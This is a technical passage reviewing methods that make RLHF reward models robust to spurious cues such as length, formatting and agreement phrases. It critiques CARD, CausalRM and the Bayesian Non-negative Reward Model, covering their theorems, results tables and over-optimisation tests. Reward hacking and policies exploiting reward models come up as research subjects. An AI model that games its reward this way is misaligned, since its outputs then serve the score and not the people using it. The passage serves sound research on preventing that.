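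and for normal variables this makes the score fully independent of length. The penalty is zero, and the model judges by nothing except length. Training may never find this solution, but a low penalty alone cannot rule it out. Comparing answers to the same prompt would be a better check.

In their length experiment, Wang and colleagues compared whole policies. They trained 60 with different settings of the penalty and 56 with an ordinary reward model, and for most of the 56 they explicitly deducted reward for length. At a given length, the policies trained with the penalty generally had higher win rates against the starting model.

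They also trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative after filtering the data so that all positive reviews mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table shows percentage accuracy on reviews that mention the concept and the size of the remaining bias, where 0 is best. Each figure is an average over three concepts.

| Reviews | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: unconditional | Accuracy: conditional | Bias: ordinary | Bias: unconditional | Bias: conditional |
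|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty leaves the least bias on all three datasets, but on IMDB its accuracy is close to chance. A classifier that guesses at random has no bias towards any concept, so low bias is only useful with good accuracy.

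In a fourth test, Wang and colleagues grouped conversations into 60 bins by the age, gender and race they mentioned. Their measure of discrimination in the policy's decisions fell from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Some components of this measure got worse. Gender bias when only a name revealed the gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264 with the conditional penalty, and age bias when the age was stated explicitly rose from 0.007 to 0.018 with both penalties.

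All four tests examine policies after PPO, so they involve response shift, and each uses a cue that the researchers had named in advance. None measures the reward model's accuracy on another preference dataset.

### One score, many sets of factors

The penalty acts on the final score and does not constrain the representation. The other two methods try to divide the representation into a block that should affect the reward and a block that should not. They can do this only if the data contain enough information to determine the blocks.

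Scores alone do not. With two factors whose weights are (1, 1), a score of 3 can come from activations of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 2). More responses do not help, because the same freedom exists for all of them at once. Write the activations as a and the weights as w, and choose any invertible matrix M. Then

w · a = (w M⁻¹) · (M a),

so the factors M a with the weights w M⁻¹ give every response exactly the same score. For example, replace the activations a₁ and a₂ with their sum and their difference. The weights change from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and a model that seemed to use two factors now seems to use one.

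Grimm and Singh (2019) faced this problem in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, which splits the rewards in simple games into parts. They note that any reward can be split in endless ways, including useless ones that divide it equally or put all of it in one part. They therefore required that an agent pursuing one part collect as little as possible of the others. In a small grid with a reward in each corner, the four learned parts matched the four corners in a successful run, but in an unsuccessful run all four rewards ended up in one part.

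Factors are identifiable if the data and such added assumptions determine them up to harmless changes. A weaker result identifies only a block of factors. It guarantees that the learned block is an invertible transformation of the true one, and so contains the same information, but not that their individual dimensions match.

### When the spurious cue is known

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove two results of the weaker kind in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. The first requires a surrogate S, a measured variable that stands for the spurious cue, such as length or the presence of a phrase. Suppose latent factors Z generate each text through an invertible function. Let Z_C be the largest set of factors that are independent of S, and Z_S the rest. The key assumption is that the probability of every event that depends on Z_S, even partly, differs between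 at least two values of S. Under these assumptions, a model of the same form, fitted perfectly to the data, recovers Z_C up to an invertible transformation.

The proof works by contradiction. The learned block is independent of S, so the probability that it falls in any given region is the same for every value of S. If the block depended on Z_S, then for some region, whether the block falls in it would also depend on Z_S, and the probability would change with S. The block must therefore depend on Z_C alone, and because the whole mapping is invertible, the block keeps all of the information in Z_C.

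Each of the assumptions is demanding:

- Invertibility means that the latent factors determine the text exactly and the text determines them. A short vector cannot preserve every detail of a long answer.
- The proof also assumes that every combination of factors can occur at every value of S. If S is length, a ten-word answer would need some chance of containing forty supporting facts.
- The assumption about changing probabilities sounds mild, but a binary cue cannot satisfy it when the factors are continuous. Suppose one spurious factor is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 without the cue and 1 with it. It falls between 0 and 1 with probability 0.34 in both cases.

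That last failure can affect the result. In the example, the factor's squared distance from 0.5 has the same distribution with and without the cue, so a learned block could mix this quantity into the good factors and remain independent of the cue. Ng and colleagues say that two values of S are enough, but under the assumption as they state it, no finite number is enough for continuous factors. Ordinary training may still avoid such mixtures, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

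A more practical difficulty is that the method defines good factors, Z_C, as whatever is independent of the cue in the data, which may leave out qualities that ought to matter. If correct answers tend to be longer, for example, correctness is not independent of length, so it belongs to the block that the method discards.

The practical method, CARD, has two stages. The first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a random latent vector and then tries to reconstruct the text from it. Its encoder uses BERT and its decoder uses GPT-2, two small older language models. It minimises

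loss = reconstruction error + β KL(distribution of Z given the text ‖ distribution of Z given S) + λ HSIC(Z_C, S).

The last term measures statistical dependence between the first block and the cue. In theory, the other two terms are enough with unlimited data, but Ng and colleagues found that adding this one helped in practice. The second stage discards Z_S and trains a small reward network on Z_C with the usual preference loss.

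On artificial data with a binary cue, where the true factors are known, the learned and true blocks predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83. Ng and colleagues attribute the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 to limited data and imperfect optimisation.

They then ran two tests on text. One again used "Yes, you are right.", with prompts where the user's opinion was sometimes wrong. The other used shoe reviews in which colour accompanied positive reviews and size accompanied negative ones. At test time they varied how often the cue pointed to the preferred response. Prompts and responses otherwise came from the same source, so the experiments test a changed correlation but no new topic, language model or group of annotators. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in per cent, across all the test mixtures.

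| Reward model | Phrase of agreement | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 | 31 |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 54 | 34 |
| CARD | 63 | 60 |
| Random scores | 49 | 49 |

CARD is clearly the most robust, but 63% is a modest accuracy for choosing between two responses. Ng and colleagues report that CARD stayed within 5 percentage points of a model trained without the added phrase, so that model could have reached at most about 68% at the same point. Much of the error must therefore come from the task or the small encoder.

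The definition of Z_C may also account for some. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, 80% of training responses with the phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness is then correlated with the cue, so the penalty pushes some information about correctness out of the block that the reward network uses.

In an ablation on the shoe reviews, most of the gain in accuracy came from passing the text through the autoencoder, before any separation. A reward model trained on both blocks together had a worst-case accuracy of 55%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model, and dropping the spurious block added only 5 more points. Separation mattered more for the bias measure, which fell from 0.42 with both blocks to 0.15 with Z_C alone.

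### When nobody has named the cue

Ng and colleagues' second theorem does without a surrogate and uses disagreement between annotators instead. Each annotator k has a reward that is a linear function of some subset of the latent factors, plus noise:

R_k = W_k · Z(A_k) + noise,

where A_k lists the factors that annotator k uses. If one annotator uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4. Under four technical assumptions, the theorem identifies the block of factors that all annotators share. A corollary says that this block is exactly the good one if every annotator uses every good factor and no spurious factor influences all of them.

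Both conditions in the corollary can easily fail. A slight preference for long answers is common enough that all annotators may have it, and length would then count as a good factor. One annotator who never checks facts would also remove factual accuracy from the shared block. Adding annotators makes it less likely that they all share a bias, but more likely that at least one ignores something important.

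The technical assumptions also ask a lot of the data:

- The distribution of an annotator's rewards must determine its parameters. Normally distributed noise of known size satisfies this, but annotators who choose between two responses never state a numerical reward.
- The latent factors must vary in as many independent directions as there are factors. A large and varied dataset could achieve this, unless two factors always move together.
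- The annotators' weights must also span all these directions. With 100 factors, this takes at least 100 annotators with sufficiently different weights, and a record of who gave each label.
- Among annotators who use the same factors, the weights must not follow any exact linear rule. This is plausible for people, but a team trained on one scoring guide might all weigh two criteria equally.

The proof also limits the learned model to the true number of factors each annotator uses and the true number they share, but nobody knows these numbers for real preferences. Ng and colleagues ran experiments only for the case with a known surrogate, so this second result has not been tested empirically.

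### An adversary in place of a named cue

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also try to avoid naming the cue. Their method, CausalRM, splits the hidden state h at the end of a response into a "causal" block of 128 dimensions and a "non-causal" block of 512. A linear head computes the reward from the causal block alone. A second network reconstructs h from both blocks, so together they have to keep the information in h.

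A third component, the adversary, is another linear head that tries to predict preferences from the non-causal block. Between this block and the adversary sits a gradient reversal layer, which leaves values unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the training signal on the way back. Each step therefore improves the adversary and changes the encoder to make the adversary's task harder. The encoder and the other heads minimise

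preference loss + 0.001 × (KL terms for both blocks) + 0.001 × reconstruction error − 0.05 × adversary's loss.

The KL terms are information bottlenecks of the kind used in InfoRM.

This design has a conceptual problem because nothing in the loss distinguishes a spurious cue from a real cause. Gradient reversal removes whatever predicts the label from the non-causal block, and spurious cues predict the label by definition. Suppose length predicts preference in the training data. Gradient reversal then pushes length out of the non-causal block, but the reconstruction term still favours keeping it somewhere, and the only other place is the causal block, which determines the reward.

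Yang and colleagues give an identifiability theorem, which again recovers the causal block up to an invertible transformation. It assumes that there are several environments which differ only in their spurious factors, and that the learned block has the same distribution in all of them. Training was meant to produce this invariance, but it uses one dataset without environment labels, and no term in the loss compares environments.

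The method still works better than one would expect from this argument. Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and on HH-RLHF dialogues. The shifted mathematics sets contain different collections of problems, and the shifted dialogue sets change prompts, responses and labels together. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. GoalRM is an earlier method that trains the hidden states to distinguish good from bad responses.

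| Reward model | Mathematics: own test | Mathematics: shifted | Dialogue: own test | Dialogue: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 |

CausalRM has the highest average in every column. It beats the ordinary model by 2.6 points on both kinds of shifted data, and by 2.2 and 1.7 points on the original tests, so most of the benefit is a general gain in accuracy and only a small part is specific to shifted data. The gain also varies by dataset. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 66.2%, but on SHP, a set of preferences from Reddit, it stayed at about 54%.

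CausalRM also improved policies trained with PPO. On the shifted mathematics sets, the policy trained with CausalRM solved 89.6% of problems, compared with 88.5% for GoalRM and 83.1% for the ordinary reward model. The InfoRM policy solved only 49.9%, largely because it often stopped before giving a final answer in the required box.

Yang and colleagues created an artificial cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses. At test time they added it to 30% of both kinds, so it no longer indicated which response was preferred. Accuracy on the original dialogue tests fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM, compared with training and testing on clean data. Wang and colleagues' penalty, which requires the cue to be specified, reached 67.1% accuracy, and CausalRM reached 70.6% without that information.

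Ablations suggest that accuracy on the tests with the prefix depends heavily on the bottlenecks. Without the adversary, it fell from 70.6% to 67.3%. Without either KL term, it fell to 46.0%, below chance. The adversary helps, but this does not show that the non-causal block has collected the spurious cues. Yang and colleagues do not report whether length or the prefix can be predicted from each block, which would test this directly.

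When preferred mathematics solutions were grouped by length, the standard deviation of the average reward across groups was 0.03 with CausalRM, 0.09 with Wang and colleagues' penalty and 0.14 with InfoRM. As with the MMD penalty, a steady average does not show that lengthening a particular answer would leave its score unchanged, because the groups contain different prompts.

A reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly invariant, so a good test also has to change something that affects quality. Yang and colleagues changed only the final boxed answer in mathematics solutions. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the reward fell in 86.1% of cases with CausalRM and 65.0% with the ordinary model. When they replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, the reward rose in 86.6% and 63.7% of cases, respectively. The second result is useful because the corrected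 answer usually contradicts the working above it, so a model that rewarded only agreement between the two would have lowered its score.

### A good block can still be unreadable

Even if every assumption held, these theorems would not provide factors that people can read. Suppose the true block contains two factors, factual accuracy f and clarity c, and the reward is f + 0.5c. A network might instead learn

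u = f + c and v = f − c.

This transformation is invertible, so it counts as a complete success under the theorems. The reward is now 0.75u + 0.25v. A developer who inspects u will find that it rises with accuracy in some responses and with clarity in others. Because v has a positive weight and rises when a response becomes less clear, someone who looked only at v could conclude that the model rewards confusing answers. Nonlinear transformations, which the theorems also cover, can mix the factors in ways that are harder to undo.

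CausalRM's training losses do little to prevent rotations from mixing its latent dimensions. They pull the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, which is unchanged by rotation, and a linear reward head can compensate by rotating its weights. The causal block has 128 dimensions, and Yang and colleagues do not name any of them or test whether they recur when the model is retrained. A developer could use such a block to build a more robust reward model and still be unable to say which properties it rewards. Determining the individual dimensions uniquely requires stronger assumptions, such as sparse, non-negative factors, under which one method is claimed to give a unique solution.

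## Sparse non-negative reward factors

The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) assumes that reward factors are sparse and non-negative. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) claim that it stays accurate on new data and resists over-optimisation, and that its score breaks down into factors people can read. The accuracy gains are mostly convincing, though their cause is unclear. The evidence for readable factors is much weaker.

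### From topics to rewards

BNRM adapts non-negative factor analysis, which researchers use to find topics in collections of documents. A topic model describes each document by its word counts b and assumes

b ~ Poisson(Φθ).

Each column of the matrix Φ is a topic, with high values for words that tend to occur together. The vector θ gives the amount of each topic in the document. No entry of Φ or θ can be negative, so the model builds documents by adding topics and can't use one topic to cancel part of another. This often produces topics that people recognise.

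In BNRM the same product gives a score:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_K Φ_K.

Here θ_k is the activation of factor k for one response, Φ_k is the factor's weight, the same for all responses, and K is 1,024. The difference between two responses' scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual.

Both θ and Φ have Gamma priors. A prior is a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the model sees any data. The Gamma density is

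p(θ) = β^α θ^(α−1) e^(−βθ) / Γ(α),

where α is called the shape, β is the rate, and Γ(α) makes the total probability 1. The shape determines how sparse typical values are. With α = 0.05 and β = 1, about 82% of draws fall below 0.01, so most factors would be almost inactive. But Duan and colleagues' algorithm uses α = β = 1. The density is then simply e^(−θ), half of all draws exceed 0.69, and only 1% fall below 0.01. This prior prefers small activations to large ones, but it does not favour vectors that are mostly zero.

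### From the hidden state to the activations

Given the data, the exact distribution of the activations has no simple formula. BNRM approximates it with a Weibull distribution, whose density is

q(θ) = (k/λ) (θ/λ)^(k−1) exp(−(θ/λ)^k).

The network computes a score in four steps:

1. The language model reads the prompt and response and produces the hidden state h.
2. Two small networks convert h into a shape k and a scale λ for each factor. The shape passes through softplus, a smooth function that is always positive. The scale passes through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
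3. For each factor, the model draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 and sets θ = λ (−ln(1 − ε))^(1/k).
4. It multiplies each activation by its weight, which comes from a learned Weibull distribution of its own, and adds up the products.

With λ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the activation is 1.39 if k = 1 and 1.86 if k = 5. A larger k also makes the draws less variable, with a standard deviation equal to the mean when k = 1 and 23% of the mean when k = 5. If ReLU returns a scale of zero, every draw is zero and the factor is switched off for that response.

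*WHAI* (2018), a paper on topic models, uses the Weibull distribution because it resembles the Gamma distribution and because a sample from it is a simple function of k, λ and a random number, so training can adjust k and λ through the sample. The two distributions are close unless the Gamma shape is very small or very large. They match exactly when the Gamma shape is 1, because a Gamma distribution with shape 1 and a Weibull distribution with k = 1 are both exponential distributions.

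Training maximises

E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))] − η KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)) − η KL(q(Φ) ‖ p(Φ)).

The first term is the usual preference loss with its sign reversed, averaged over the random draws. The other two terms penalise activations and weights whose distributions differ from the priors. If η = 1 and the penalty on the shared weights counts once for the whole dataset, the expression is the standard Bayesian objective, a lower bound on the log-probability of the labels.

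### What is left of the prior at a weight of 0.00001

Duan and colleagues set η to 0.00001. This is close to the Bayesian value for the factor weights. All the training pairs share one set of weights, so if the preference loss is an average over 40,000 pairs, the Bayesian value is 1/40,000, or 0.000025. The activations differ for each response, so η is 100,000 times smaller than the Bayesian value for them.

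The penalty on activations also does something unexpected. With the prior e^(−θ) and k = 1, it comes to

KL = λ − 1 − ln λ.

This is 0 when λ = 1, 1.4 when λ = 0.1, 3.6 when λ = 0.01 and infinite when λ = 0. The prior therefore works against ReLU, which produces the very zeros that the prior penalises without limit. Any program has to hold λ slightly above zero to avoid an infinite loss. A different Gamma shape would not remove the conflict, because the general formula always contains −α ln λ. (*WHAI* prints this formula with its sign reversed.)

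For the factors with the largest weights, the penalty pushes activations down much more weakly than the preference loss can move them. The largest weights that Duan and colleagues list are about 0.03. If the model gives the wrong response a probability of 30%, a small change in the activation of a factor with that weight changes the preference loss by 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 times as much. The same change in activation changes the penalty by η(1 − 1/λ) times as much. When the scale λ is large, the penalty pushes the activation down, but this rate never exceeds 0.00001, which is 900 times smaller than 0.009. The rate reaches 0.009 in magnitude only when λ falls to about 0.001, where the penalty pushes the activation up.

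Whatever sparsity the activations have must therefore come mainly from ReLU. The paper's ablation also suggests that the prior matters little. When Duan and colleagues lowered η to 0.000001 for a Gemma 2B model, its accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7%, against 64.5% for an ordinary reward model. They call this their weakest setting, but in their main results the same model with η = 0.00001 scores 72.5%. Cutting the prior's influence tenfold therefore did not lower accuracy on this benchmark. They found that 0.00001 gave the best average over four test sets and that accuracy varied only moderately with η. They did not report a run with η = 0.

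BNRM's advantage over an ordinary reward model could also come from its larger output network, its non-negative terms, the random noise in its activations during training, or its higher learning rate. Duan and colleagues write that all settings except η follow *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), but they list a learning rate of 0.00005 for BNRM and 0.00001 for the baselines. The higher rate could explain why BNRM exceeded 71.75% accuracy after a quarter of a pass through the data, a level that the baselines struggled to reach after one and a half passes. An ordinary reward model trained at the higher rate would have been a useful control.

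### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

For the main comparison, Duan and colleagues trained on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a varied collection of preference data. They held out 8,000 pairs as the in-distribution test. The shifted tests are RewardBench; HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness; and MT-Bench, which contains judgements of multi-turn conversations. They used two small language models, Gemma 2B and the newer Gemma 2 2B. The table gives percentage accuracy for an ordinary reward model, *InfoRM*'s information bottleneck, and BNRM.

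| Language model and pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| | InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| | BNRM | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| | InfoRM | 76.2 | 85.4 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| | BNRM | 77.0 | 86.4 | 76.1 | 73.2 |
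| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | Ordinary | 74.5 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| | InfoRM | 73.9 | 83.9 | 74.6 | 79.2 |
| | BNRM | 77.2 | 87.8 | 76.8 | 79.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | Ordinary | 76.6 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| | InfoRM | 77.3 | 85.4 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| | BNRM | 78.8 | 88.2 | 78.2 | 79.5 |

BNRM beats the ordinary model in all 16 comparisons. Its higher learning rate alone is unlikely to explain this. The Gemma 2B version of BNRM trained on 40,000 pairs is more accurate on every test than the ordinary model trained on 400,000, even though the ordinary model had ten times as many training steps to make up for its lower learning rate.

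The advantage shrinks as the starting point improves. For Gemma 2B, the average gain over the four tests is 8.2 points with 40,000 pairs and 7.0 with 400,000. For Gemma 2 2B, the gains are 3.5 and 2.3 points. These gains vary more with the language model than with the amount of data.

BNRM's average score is 1.0 to 2.5 points higher than InfoRM's. InfoRM scores slightly higher on HHH in the smallest setting and 1.2 points higher on RewardBench in the largest, although the published table marks BNRM's score as the best. InfoRM also does better on the Chat Hard part of RewardBench in three of the four settings, by up to 5.3 points (57.0% versus 51.7%).

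The main result is a 13.3-point gain on HHH, but HHH is no harder for the ordinary reward models than familiar data. The ordinary Gemma 2B model scores 70.3% on HHH and 68.8% on its own held-out data, and the Gemma 2 2B model scores almost 10 points higher on HHH. The HHH pairs must be easier or more cleanly labelled, so a high score on them does not show that a model handles distribution shift well.

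A fairer check is to compare BNRM's gains on the shifted tests with its gain on the held-out pairs. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs, BNRM gains 5.4 points on the held-out pairs, 6.1 on MT-Bench and 13.3 on HHH. With Gemma 2 2B and 400,000 pairs, it gains 2.2 points on the held-out pairs, 3.0 on MT-Bench and 1.8 on HHH. The additional gain on a shifted test is therefore large only on HHH with Gemma 2B, the older language model. InfoRM has the same additional gain there, so this gain does not depend on non-negative factors.

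Duan and colleagues also combined BNRM with the method from *Regularizing Hidden States*, which keeps training the model to generate text while it learns the reward. In the smallest setting, the combination scored 2.6 points higher than that method alone on held-out pairs and 3.7 points higher on HHH. In the largest setting, it scored 0.2 points lower on held-out pairs and the same on HHH.

### Wrong labels and a stronger starting point

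BNRM performs well even when some training labels are wrong. When Duan and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in Gemma 2B's 40,000 training pairs, BNRM's lead over the ordinary model grew to 16.8 points on HHH and from 6.1 to 8.4 on MT-Bench, but fell from 8.0 to 6.5 on RewardBench.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. Flipping a quarter of the labels should not improve a model, but the Gemma 2 2B version of BNRM scored 80.6% on RewardBench with the noisy labels and 79.7% with the clean ones. One of the baselines also scored 2.1 points higher on held-out pairs with the noisy labels. Differences of one or two points in these tables may therefore mean little. Two different baselines, one trained on 40,000 pairs and the other on 400,000, have the same five RewardBench scores, which may be a copying error.

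Finally, Duan and colleagues applied BNRM to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong public reward model, using Skywork's own preference data. Its RewardBench score rose from 92.5% to 93.6%. They describe this as full fine-tuning, but they state in the appendix that they updated only the output stage. They compared the new score with the public model's published score. Training the original model further on the same data with an ordinary head would show how much of the 1.1-point gain comes from BNRM.

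### Length correlation and the effect of style

The evidence that BNRM ignores spurious cues comes from RM-Bench, whose Hard level pairs a plain correct response with a longer, better-formatted wrong one. On this level, response length correlated with score at 0.488 for an ordinary Gemma 2B reward model and 0.123 for BNRM. Duan and colleagues conclude that BNRM relies much less on length.

A correlation across many prompts does not measure this directly, because the prompt's own offset c(x) affects it. Suppose a reward model scores each response by its length plus an offset that is independent of length. If the offset's variance is V times the variance of length, the correlation is

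1 / √(1 + V).

The correlation is 0.488 for V = 3.2 and 0.123 for V = 65, but in both cases the model always picks the longer of two responses. A low correlation could therefore come from larger differences between prompts, with no change in how the model compares two responses to the same prompt.

RM-Bench accuracy compares answers to the same prompt, so it is more informative. Here are the results in per cent.

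| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4 | 61.7 | 33.6 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 75.1 |
| BNRM | 82.9 | 62.1 | 36.3 | 55.2 | 49.5 | 86.5 |

Hard accuracy rose by 2.7 points, but Easy accuracy rose by 6.5. The gap between them widened from 42.8 to 46.6 points, so the influence of style grew. BNRM still gives the more elaborate wrong answer a higher score than the correct one in almost two-thirds of the Hard comparisons.

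BNRM's overall RM-Bench score rose by 3.1 points, from 57.3% to 60.4%. Safety, one of four equally weighted domains, contributed 2.9 of those points. Accuracy on code fell below chance. BNRM has evidently learned to judge refusals better, but these results do not show a general reduction in length or formatting bias.

### Policies trained with BNRM

Duan and colleagues tested over-optimisation with best-of-n sampling on 1,000 prompts, with n up to 405. On Gemma 2 2B, answers chosen by the ordinary reward model had a high proxy reward but the lowest gold reward, while BNRM's choices had the highest gold reward. The test is fairly mild, since Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers. The gold model also seems to share its training data with the proxies, judging by the "Unified-Feedback" in its name, and a cue that misleads both models would not show up as over-optimisation.

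They then used the Skywork version of BNRM to train two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO on 20,000 prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training. Its last two rows compare the averages Duan and colleagues print with the actual averages of the eight scores above.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1: before | Llama-3.1: after | OpenRLHF-Llama3: before | OpenRLHF-Llama3: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
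| GSM8K (mathematics) | 83.93 | 82.49 | 74.83 | 77.10 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 77.21 | 74.66 | 72.51 | 60.68 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.83 | 78.20 | 44.92 | 52.41 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 72.31 | 70.72 | 54.45 | 57.51 |
| RACE (reading) | 66.50 | 83.31 | 79.21 | 75.68 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 64.52 | 67.72 | 61.20 | 55.71 |
| HumanEval (code) | 70.12 | 70.73 | 60.98 | 64.63 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 32.64 | 71.99 | 48.53 | 54.30 |
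| Average as printed | 62.83 | 74.98 | 55.68 | 62.25 |
| Average recomputed | 67.51 | 74.98 | 62.08 | 62.25 |

The printed averages are right for BNRM but too low for the untrained policies and all five other reward-modelling methods in the comparison. The baseline averages may come from a different set of benchmarks, but the paper does not mention one. The June 2026 version, which carries the ICML proceedings notice, still contains these figures.

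The corrected gain is 7.5 points rather than 12.2 for Llama-3.1, and 0.2 points rather than 6.6 for OpenRLHF-Llama3. For the OpenRLHF-Llama3 policy, four of the five other methods also have higher averages than BNRM, and the best reaches 63.9%.

Most of the remaining gain for Llama-3.1 comes from TriviaQA and RACE. Without them, the average rises only from 73.5% to 74.1%. It seems unlikely that 20,000 general prompts taught the policy enough facts to raise its trivia score from 33% to 72%, especially since its MMLU score fell. Before training, the model may have given many correct answers in a form that the automatic marker rejected. Duan and colleagues do not examine this possibility. In any case, these benchmarks measure capability, so a policy could score well on them while exploiting its reward model on open-ended requests.

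### What GPT-5 calls the factors

Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to describe the 20 factors with the largest weights. For each one, they gave GPT-5 the factor's weight and the responses that activated it most strongly. GPT-5 returned a short name, an explanation and a judgement of whether the factor was a reward, a penalty or mixed. The paper shows three of these descriptions.

| Factor | Weight | GPT-5's name | What activates it |
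|---|---|---|---|
| 343 | 0.0302 | Safety misfire / low-quality reply | Refusals of harmless requests, harmful instructions, poor answers |
| 238 | 0.0293 | Terse one-liners and refusals | Very short responses, whether or not brevity suits the request |
| 491 | 0.0289 | Step-by-step instructional writing | Numbered steps, bullet lists and subheadings |

None of these three factors tracks whether an answer is good. Factor 238 responds to brevity. GPT-5 describes Factor 491 as reflecting instructional style more than factual depth or correctness. Formatting has one of the largest weights in the model, although Duan and colleagues argue that sparse weights retain meaningful factors and suppress spurious ones. A prior towards small weights, like an information bottleneck, can keep a spurious cue that predicts the labels.

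Factor 343 is also hard to use as an explanation, because its description covers opposite behaviours. It activates most strongly on a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon, but it also activates on detailed instructions for crimes. Someone who knew only the label would struggle to predict which safety responses activate it. Of its 149 high-activation examples, 41 are not about safety.

The descriptions summarise examples that GPT-5 had already seen. Duan and colleagues did not ask GPT-5 or a person to use them to predict activations on new responses, which a readable label has to make possible.

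### Terms that can only add

All activations and weights are at least zero, so no factor can lower a score. This makes "safety misfire" an odd name for Factor 343. The refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon was the rejected response in its pair, yet its Factor 343 activation of 0.97 added 0.97 × 0.0302, or 0.029, to its score.

BNRM can still rank such an answer below a better one, as long as other factors add more to the better one's score. But no factor can lower the score in this formula, so GPT-5 would be wrong to call any of them a penalty. GPT-5 was told that both quantities are non-negative, and was then asked to judge from the examples whether a factor stands for good or bad behaviour. Its answer describes the kind of behaviour a factor occurs with, and may be the opposite of the factor's effect on the score.

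Non-negativity does not prevent the model from disliking something. Suppose a score falls by 0.4 for every error e, and no response has more than five errors. Then

−0.4e = 0.4 × (5 − e) − 2.

The constant −2 cancels in every comparison, so the model can reward the absence of errors and never needs a negative weight. The factor would then be active in good responses and would have to be called "few errors". A person looking for what lowers the reward would have to infer it from what is missing.

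The size of the contributions also makes the score hard to interpret. A difference of 0.029 raises the probability that one response wins from 50% to 50.7%. A one-point gap in score, which corresponds to a 73% probability, would require about 34 differences of this size, all in the same direction. Other activations may be larger, but if they are similar, each preference results from dozens of small terms, and a short list of named factors would explain little of it.

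### Amplified and rectified pairs

Duan and colleagues compare activations with and without the weights and describe two effects of the weights, which they call amplification and rectification. Amplification occurs in 1,936 RewardBench pairs (64.9%), where the preferred response scores higher on activations alone and the weights enlarge its lead. Rectification occurs in another 761 pairs (25.5%), where the rejected response would score higher on activations alone, but near-zero weights suppress the misleading factors.

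The two groups make up 90.4% of the test set, but this cannot be the share of pairs that the weights ranked correctly, because the Gemma 2B model in this analysis averages 72.5% on RewardBench. Averaging the four parts of the benchmark differently cannot explain the difference, since the model exceeds 90% only on Chat, the smallest part. The counts probably include pairs in which only some factors follow the pattern.

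Whether a pair needs rectifying also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose two factors have weights (1, 0.2), and their activations are (2, 1) for the preferred response and (1, 3) for the rejected one. The unweighted activations sum to 3 and 4, which ranks the rejected response higher. The weighted scores are 2.2 and 1.6, so the weights appear to rectify the error.

Dividing the second factor's activations by 5 and multiplying its weight by 5 gives weights of (1, 1) and activations of (2, 0.2) and (1, 0.6). The scores are still 2.2 and 1.6, but the activations alone now give the right order, so there is nothing left to rectify. The model is the same in both cases. Its priors favor some scales over others, but only weakly at a penalty weight of 0.00001.

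### Is the factorisation unique?

Duan and colleagues state that their decomposition is unique, apart from the order and scale of the factors. Their argument relies on *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), which studies when a data table R determines the non-negative factors that reproduce it. Each column of R describes one item, such as a document.

Its theorem for a single factor requires, among other conditions, an item that contains that factor and no other. This is the selective window condition. The theorem also requires R to contain K − 1 linearly independent columns, where K is the number of factors. (Columns are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others.) Duan and colleagues discuss the selective window condition and add a sparsity requirement, but they do not mention the condition on independent columns, which BNRM cannot meet.

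In a topic model, each document's column contains thousands of word counts, but a response in BNRM supplies only one score, so its column is a single number. Any non-zero number is a multiple of any other, so at most one column can be independent, while the theorem requires 1,023 independent columns for BNRM's 1,024 factors.

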